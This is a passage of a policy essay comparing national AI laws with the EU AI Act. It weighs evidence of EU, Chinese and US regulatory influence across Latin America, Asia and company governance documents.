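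Peru has had an AI law since 2023. According to the International Bar Association's June 2026 article *Artificial intelligence*, the version updated in 2025 classifies systems by their risk to human rights and civil liberties. The law treats software that helps to hire or dismiss workers as high-risk and makes human oversight, record-keeping and transparency about the algorithm mandatory for it. The article does not mention a conformity assessment.

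Brazil's Senate approved a bill in late 2024 that sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, after industry opposition had weakened some of the high-risk provisions. Colombia's Bill 025 of 2026 would require risk and impact assessments, transparency, human oversight and monitoring for systems that could seriously affect people's rights. Canada's government proposed duties for "high-impact" systems in its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but the bill lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and Canada has no such law today.

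### Does the EU model have many followers?

The International Bar Association article is headlined "Latin America follows EU model on regulation". Jose Luis Ambrosy, a Chilean lawyer quoted in it, describes the regional agenda as adopting a general, risk-based framework inspired by Europe. But Anda Bologa argues in a survey for the think tank CEPA that the AI Act is "inspiring few others". Bologa found European-style rules only in Peru, in the drafts of Canada and Brazil, and in Norway, which is incorporating the Act into its law.

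Although their conclusions differ, both accounts describe Peru and Brazil as close to the EU. They differ mainly on how much of the EU model a country must adopt, and at what stage of legislation, to count as following it. The International Bar Association article treats risk classes as the sign of the EU model and counts bills, such as one before Chile's Congress. Bologa gives more weight to what companies must do before launch, and to bans and large fines. On that basis, South Korea borrows the EU's language of "risk" and "transparency" but leaves out its heavy checks. The choice of countries also matters, since Bologa's survey includes some, such as the United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore, that have preferred existing laws or voluntary guidance.

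The number of countries that appear to follow the EU model therefore depends heavily on the test. If the test is risk classes with some attached duties, in either a law or a bill, then South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Peru, Brazil, Colombia and Chile all resemble the EU to some degree. If the test is an enacted law with a compulsory conformity assessment, Vietnam is the only clear case among the countries in the table. The stricter test is better for deciding whether a country has adopted the EU model, because risk language is much more common than conformity assessment. The looser test is still useful for identifying countries that might adopt the model next.

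Bologa's 2025 survey is also out of date. It omits the laws that Vietnam and Kazakhstan adopted at the end of that year, which weaken the claim that Europe has almost no imitators. Canada's bill, one of the survey's few examples of imitation, is described as unfinished but had already lapsed, which strengthens the claim. Japan's new law has since taken effect, but it fits Bologa's description of a country that prefers voluntary measures.

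### Copying the text without the institutions

Even a close copy of the EU's rules may work differently in a country with fewer regulators and less money. Arias Rivera (2026) makes this criticism of Colombia's Bill 025 in *Colombia is Preparing a Poor Copy of the EU's AI Act*. The bill would make the science ministry the national AI authority and let it update the list of high-risk uses after public consultation. It would also require impact assessments and oversight, but Arias Rivera finds it unclear who would do this work and with what resources. Officials would need technical knowledge, the power to inspect and the ability to work with foreign regulators.

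Dividing duties between companies is also difficult. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system must document it and show that it complies, while the organisation using it is mainly responsible for human oversight and monitoring. Many Colombian companies would be using models built abroad, with no access to the training data or internal tests. If the law required them to explain or audit those models, they could not comply, and the foreign developer might face little pressure. A Colombian regulator could then fine a small local lender for failing to produce documents that only an American company has.

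This is a prediction about a bill, so there is no enforcement record to test it against. The bill's prospects are uncertain because the party behind it left government shortly after introducing it. But the same concern applies outside Colombia. Bologa reports similar doubts about Peru's capacity for oversight, and the EU postponed its own high-risk duties partly because national authorities were not ready. For a country with fewer resources, the number of trained inspectors may better indicate how closely its system resembles the EU's in practice than the number of articles its law shares with the EU's.

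## Whether resemblance shows EU, Chinese or US influence

Vietnam's law requires conformity assessments and Kazakhstan's bans social scoring. Both provisions resemble parts of the EU AI Act, but that alone does not show that the EU influenced either government. Two governments with the same problem may choose the same solution independently, or both may copy a third text. In its forecast, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) counts an EU-like law elsewhere as a Brussels Effect only if the EU helped to cause it.

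### The OECD definition as a common source

South Korea's definition of an AI system is almost the same as the EU's, but the similarity doesn't show whether South Korea copied the EU, the OECD or both. Almada (2025) notes in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that the Act incorporates the OECD's definition. South Korea is an OECD member and could have taken the definition directly from the OECD.

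A researcher could separate these possibilities by looking for places where the Act departs from the OECD text and the Korean law follows the Act. The list of high-impact uses is a better place to look than the definition, which contains no such list. But the Korean and European lists would probably overlap somewhat even without copying. Both include hiring and lending, where Siegmann and Anderljung expected people across the world to find AI controversial.

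Ideas appear to have moved in both directions between the EU and the OECD. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2020 report by Access Now, a digital rights group, which found that ethics guidelines from an EU expert group had contributed to the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries signed. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, treats such influence through international agreements as a Brussels effect "at one remove" from EU law. The Access Now finding concerns principles such as trustworthiness, though, not the definition.

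### Better evidence of influence

| Evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting records that cite a foreign law | Lawmakers knew the law and considered it | They may have cited it and then chosen something else |
| Timing | A law cannot derive from a later one | Drafts circulate for years before adoption |
| Copied wording | Two drafters rarely invent the same unusual phrase | Both may have copied a third text |
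| Treaty or market-access obligations | The government has a concrete reason to conform | The obligation may fall on exporters only |
| Technical assistance | Foreign advisers had a route into the drafting | Officials may ignore the advice |

Brazil shows why one kind of evidence is rarely enough to judge foreign influence. According to Siegmann and Anderljung, the member of the lower house in charge of an early AI bill said that the EU's efforts were its main inspiration. Yet that bill took a sector-by-sector approach and created no AI regulator, which made it look more American than European. A researcher who had only the drafting record would have overstated the EU's influence on the bill, but might have missed it by reading only the text. The later Senate bill, with its risk classes, is much closer to the EU's approach.

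A claim of influence also has to fit the dates. Peru passed its AI law in 2023, a year before the EU adopted the final Act, so Peruvian legislators cannot have copied that text. They could have copied the European Commission's proposal, which had been public since April 2021.

### The EU: a forecast and its outcome

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote their forecast two years before the Act became law, so events can now test parts of it.

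| Forecast in 2022 | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Other countries are reasonably likely to adopt the risk-based approach | South Korea, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Peru have laws with risk classes or high-risk duties |
| There is a "decent chance" that others, especially liberal democracies, will ban some of the same uses | Of the six countries compared with South Korea earlier, only Kazakhstan has a list of bans in force |
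| Copying is particularly likely among the EU's major trading partners | Norway is incorporating the Act, but Switzerland and the United Kingdom are not |
| EU-like rules may enter American law through the states | Colorado passed a similar law and then repealed it |
| Companies will sell some EU-compliant products elsewhere | Too early to judge for high-risk systems, whose duties start in December 2027 |

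The forecast correctly predicted that countries would adopt the general idea of sorting AI by risk, but it was less accurate about which countries would do so and how much else of the European model they would adopt. Kazakhstan has gone further towards that model than Switzerland, which is hard to explain by trade with the EU. The forecast was about European influence, and even the cases that match it show only resemblance to the European model.

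The strongest case of influence is Norway, which adopts most of the EU's single-market law under the European Economic Area treaty. Switzerland is similar to Norway and has close ties to the EU, but it is outside that arrangement. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Bologa's survey for CEPA, describes the Swiss plan as targeted changes to existing laws, together with the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Swiss officials still want their rules to be compatible with the EU's so that Swiss companies don't suffer. The contrast suggests that the treaty matters more than geography or trade, although two countries are a small sample.

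Most countries have no such treaty, and the AI Act gives them little reason to copy it, since their exporters of high-risk software must meet EU requirements whatever their own parliaments do. The GDPR did offer an incentive, because personal data could flow more easily to countries whose data protection rules the European Commission judged equivalent. Japan strengthened its rules and received a favourable decision. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a similar clause for AI unlikely.

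For other countries, the evidence consists mostly of assertions. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), which tracks parliaments in 68 countries, names Morocco, Peru and Türkiye as places where the EU AI Act has influenced legislation. The note that names them does not explain how. It also calls Brazil's Senate bill "inspired by the EU AI Act". Siegmann and Anderljung provide some support for this, reporting that the Senate's drafting commission would explicitly consider the EU's rules. The Union's list is a good guide to where to look for drafting records, but those records are still needed to show influence.

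Almada also lists ways the EU could help a foreign government follow its model, such as training regulators or supporting new institutions, which would count as technical assistance. To use such help as evidence of EU influence on a particular law, a researcher would have to show that EU advisers worked with the people who wrote it.

### Why countries might copy only part of the Act

In *The EU AI Act in a global perspective*, Almada (2026) argues that the Act is hard to copy. It has 113 articles and thirteen annexes, and it uses the methods of product safety law to protect fundamental rights as well as health. Many governments lack the technical and legal staff to administer its rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Companies may lobby against it, and politicians who want "digital sovereignty" may avoid following the EU on principle. Almada adds that for most countries,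 copying the Act may be neither necessary nor sufficient to address local concerns.

Almada's argument fits the pattern in national laws, where risk classes are common and conformity assessments are rare. A government short of inspectors would keep the risk classes and drop the assessments. But a government that had never read the EU's AI Act might also write a short list of risky uses without requiring assessments, so the pattern is consistent with either weak EU influence or none. Vietnam fits the argument less well, because its law includes conformity assessment despite the difficulty. The law's text doesn't show whether officials can carry out the assessments.

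Crum favours a different explanation for partial copying, an experimentalist account in which governments, including the EU, borrow selectively from one another. Crum thinks this account fits AI better than it fitted data protection, because privacy law had decades of precedent behind it, whereas nobody knows which AI rules work. The Act is also largely procedural and leaves much to later decisions. The EU's use of the OECD definition of AI is a small piece of evidence for Crum's view.

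But governments have had little to learn from so far. Siegmann and Anderljung, following the political scientists Charles Shipan and Craig Volden, distinguish learning, which means copying a policy after it has succeeded elsewhere, from imitation, which means copying it before anyone knows the results. The EU's high-risk duties have not started, so any country that has already copied them was imitating. Crum's account can be properly tested only once the EU has a record of enforcement. If it is right, governments would probably then cite that record when they amend their own laws, and some would drop rules that failed in Europe.

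### Companies that cite the EU AI Act

The best-known evidence on whether companies follow the Act abroad comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity linked to the news company. It analysed 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*).

That percentage says little until one knows how many companies cite the Act at all. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), based on nearly the same sample of 2,972, gives the other figures:

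- 13% of companies, or about 386, say they follow a formal AI governance framework.
- 53% of those, or about 205, cite the EU AI Act. That is 7% of the sample.
- 47% of those 205, or about 96, are based outside the EU. That is 3% of the sample.

One page of the report gives 28.7% instead of 13%, but the accompanying text says nearly nine in ten companies named no framework, which fits the lower figure.

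The sample contains 676 companies from Europe excluding the United Kingdom, so at least 77% of the sample is outside the EU, but only 47% of the companies that cite the Act are. At least 16% of the EU companies cite it, compared with at most about 4% of the others. Some foreign companies therefore take notice of the Act, but EU companies are much more likely to do so.

The Act can apply to companies based outside the EU. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have "no legal obligation to follow it", but later explains that it covers any organisation whose AI systems are used in the EU. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany will have to comply for that product. Greenleaf distinguishes this legal reach from voluntary adoption, and only voluntary adoption is the de facto Brussels Effect. To find that effect, researchers would have to check whether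 the American company also applies the EU's requirements to the version it sells in Brazil or India.

Market access appears to explain many of the citations. About 34 companies in the non-EU group (35%) are American, and more than half of these are in information technology. Many such companies have customers in Europe. Hajdari also reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to keep access to the EU market.

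Citing the Act is also different from complying with it. The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO used a language model to search company documents for explicit statements, checked at least 10% of the sample by hand and invited companies to correct the results. This method can miss a company that complies without saying so, and can count one that mentions the Act but changes nothing. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article sympathetic to the Act, acknowledges that mentions in company policies are not the real test and notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by making separate versions for Europe.

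Privacy documents show less influence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found "only faint traces" of the AI Act in those of language model providers. Only Mistral, a French company, referred to it explicitly, while GDPR terms were still common. Privacy policies are an unlikely place to discuss AI safety rules, so this does not refute the Foundation's finding, but it does suggest that the AI Act has not yet changed standard company documents as the GDPR did.

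### China: technology, diplomacy and law

China's influence abroad works mainly through products and infrastructure. *The Beijing Effect*, which draws on legal documents and four years of fieldwork in one host country, describes how Chinese technology companies gain influence over data governance in developing countries by building networks and data centres there. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (Thibaut 2026) explains how this can keep customers dependent. Chinese suppliers sell telecoms networks, cloud services, applications and governance frameworks as a package. A government that buys one part has a reason to buy the next, because the parts work together, and replacing them becomes expensive. By 2021 Huawei had built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks.

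But buying a network does not mean adopting China's AI rules. Siegmann and Anderljung saw some chance that governments sharing the Chinese Communist Party's goals would copy those rules. However, none of the national laws compared earlier clearly has either of the Chinese features on the checklist. Kazakhstan's apparent ban on unlawful outputs comes closest.

Chinese rules can still reach foreign users without any legislation, much as EU rules do through the de facto Brussels Effect. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* warns that the Chinese Communist Party's information controls are built into Chinese AI models and spread with them. A chatbot might then avoid a political topic with a user in Nairobi, even though Kenyan law permits discussing it.

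Diplomatic support is also weak evidence of legal copying. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, presented a thirteen-point action plan on global AI governance and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026) found in May 2026 that developing countries had not explicitly endorsed this push or backed the organisation, though they used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars. China had more success at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted its 2024 resolution on AI and development by consensus, but because no country opposed the resolution, its adoption cannot show which countries follow China.

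Governments often support several powers at once. John Lee of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, notes that ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, both welcomed China's Global AI Governance Initiative and adopted a joint statement on AI with the United States. Vietnam is a clearer example. Thibaut lists it among the states whose positions align with China's in AI diplomacy, yet its AI law resembles the EU's more closely than almost any other country's does.

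The case for Chinese influence looks strongest in technical assistance. China runs workshops for officials from developing countries and has set up AI cooperation centres with Laos and with the BRICS group of emerging economies. Researchers could next check whether officials who attended the workshops went on to draft AI rules, and whether those rules contain Chinese features that earlier drafts lacked. They could also compare dates, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI cannot explain content controls that a country already had. Basu says such controls have spread to countries as different as Iran, Russia, India and Indonesia, mainly for domestic political reasons.

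Data localisation rules, which require companies to store or process data inside a country, show how easily one indicator can support several stories. Stanford HAI counts the measures that each region had adopted by the end of 2024:

| Region | Data localisation measures |
|---|---|
| East Asia and the Pacific | 77 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 71 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 66 |
| North America | 3 |

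Regional totals are weak evidence that China influenced data localisation rules. The totals are high in Asia and in Africa, where Huawei built many networks, but Europe and Central Asia has nearly as many rules, and governments there may have acted to protect privacy or to keep data from foreign intelligence agencies. Others may simply want local data centres and the jobs that come with them. The totals are also hard to compare, since sub-Saharan Africa has more than forty countries and North America very few. A better test would follow individual countries over time and check whether those that signed Chinese infrastructure contracts passed more of these rules afterwards than similar countries that did not.

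### The United States: pressure and domestic lobbying

American influence is harder to detect because it may lead a country not to pass a law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington Effect" unlikely because the United States was unlikely to write stricter rules than the EU. That reasoning leaves out governments that weaken or delay their own rules to please Washington or to compete with the United States.

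The American position changed in 2025. Stanford HAI's timeline lists a January order that removed earlier AI rules, then a July action plan and an order on AI exports. In December, several countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led agreement on supply chains for chips and AI hardware. Basu reports that at the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack". Buying American chips or joining a supply-chain agreement does not show that a country has adopted American rules, just as buying a Huawei network does not show that it has adopted Chinese ones.

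Several light-touch policies predate the 2025 change in US policy, so it cannot have caused them. South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act, with its small fines and lack of bans, in December 2024. The United Kingdom suggested in 2021 that it would leave AI largely to sector regulators, years before it and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025 because a parliamentary session ended. Earlier US policy could have influenced these governments, but showing that would require drafting records.

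The industry opposition that weakened Brazil's bill looks like domestic pressure, but domestic and foreign pressure can be hard to tell apart because the companies that lobby a parliament may be local branches of American ones. It is useful to classify pressure by who made the demand. An American company's request to Brazil's Congress for an exemption is industry lobbying, while a threat of tariffs from American trade officials unless Brazil drops a clause is government influence and belongs with market-access obligations in the list of tests.

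The best-documented case of American pressure concerns the EU itself. Crum writes that pressure from the Trump administration, together with similar signals from European companies and politicians, led the European Commission to consider pausing the AI Act. Even in this case, the American pressure coincided with the European signals, and the law that later postponed the high-risk duties gave only practical reasons. If a third country delays its rules because the EU did, American pressure may have influenced it indirectly, through the EU.

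South Korea's grace period for enforcement came after the American change of policy, so the United States could have influenced it. But Korean start-ups were unprepared, which is a sufficient domestic reason for the grace period. A trade agreement that mentioned the grace period, or minutes in which Korean ministers discussed an American request for it, would be much stronger evidence of American influence than the timing.

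Copied wording can reveal American influence where a country adopts voluntary standards. The most likely source is the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a national guideline that reproduced its categories would be good evidence of borrowing. In the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO data, roughly 46 companies cite the NIST framework, about 12% of those that name any framework, compared with 205 that cite the EU AI Act. Technical assistance may now be a weaker route to influence for the United States than for China. Basu reports that the US government has cut its cyber diplomacy staff and left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps other countries build their capacity to govern technology.
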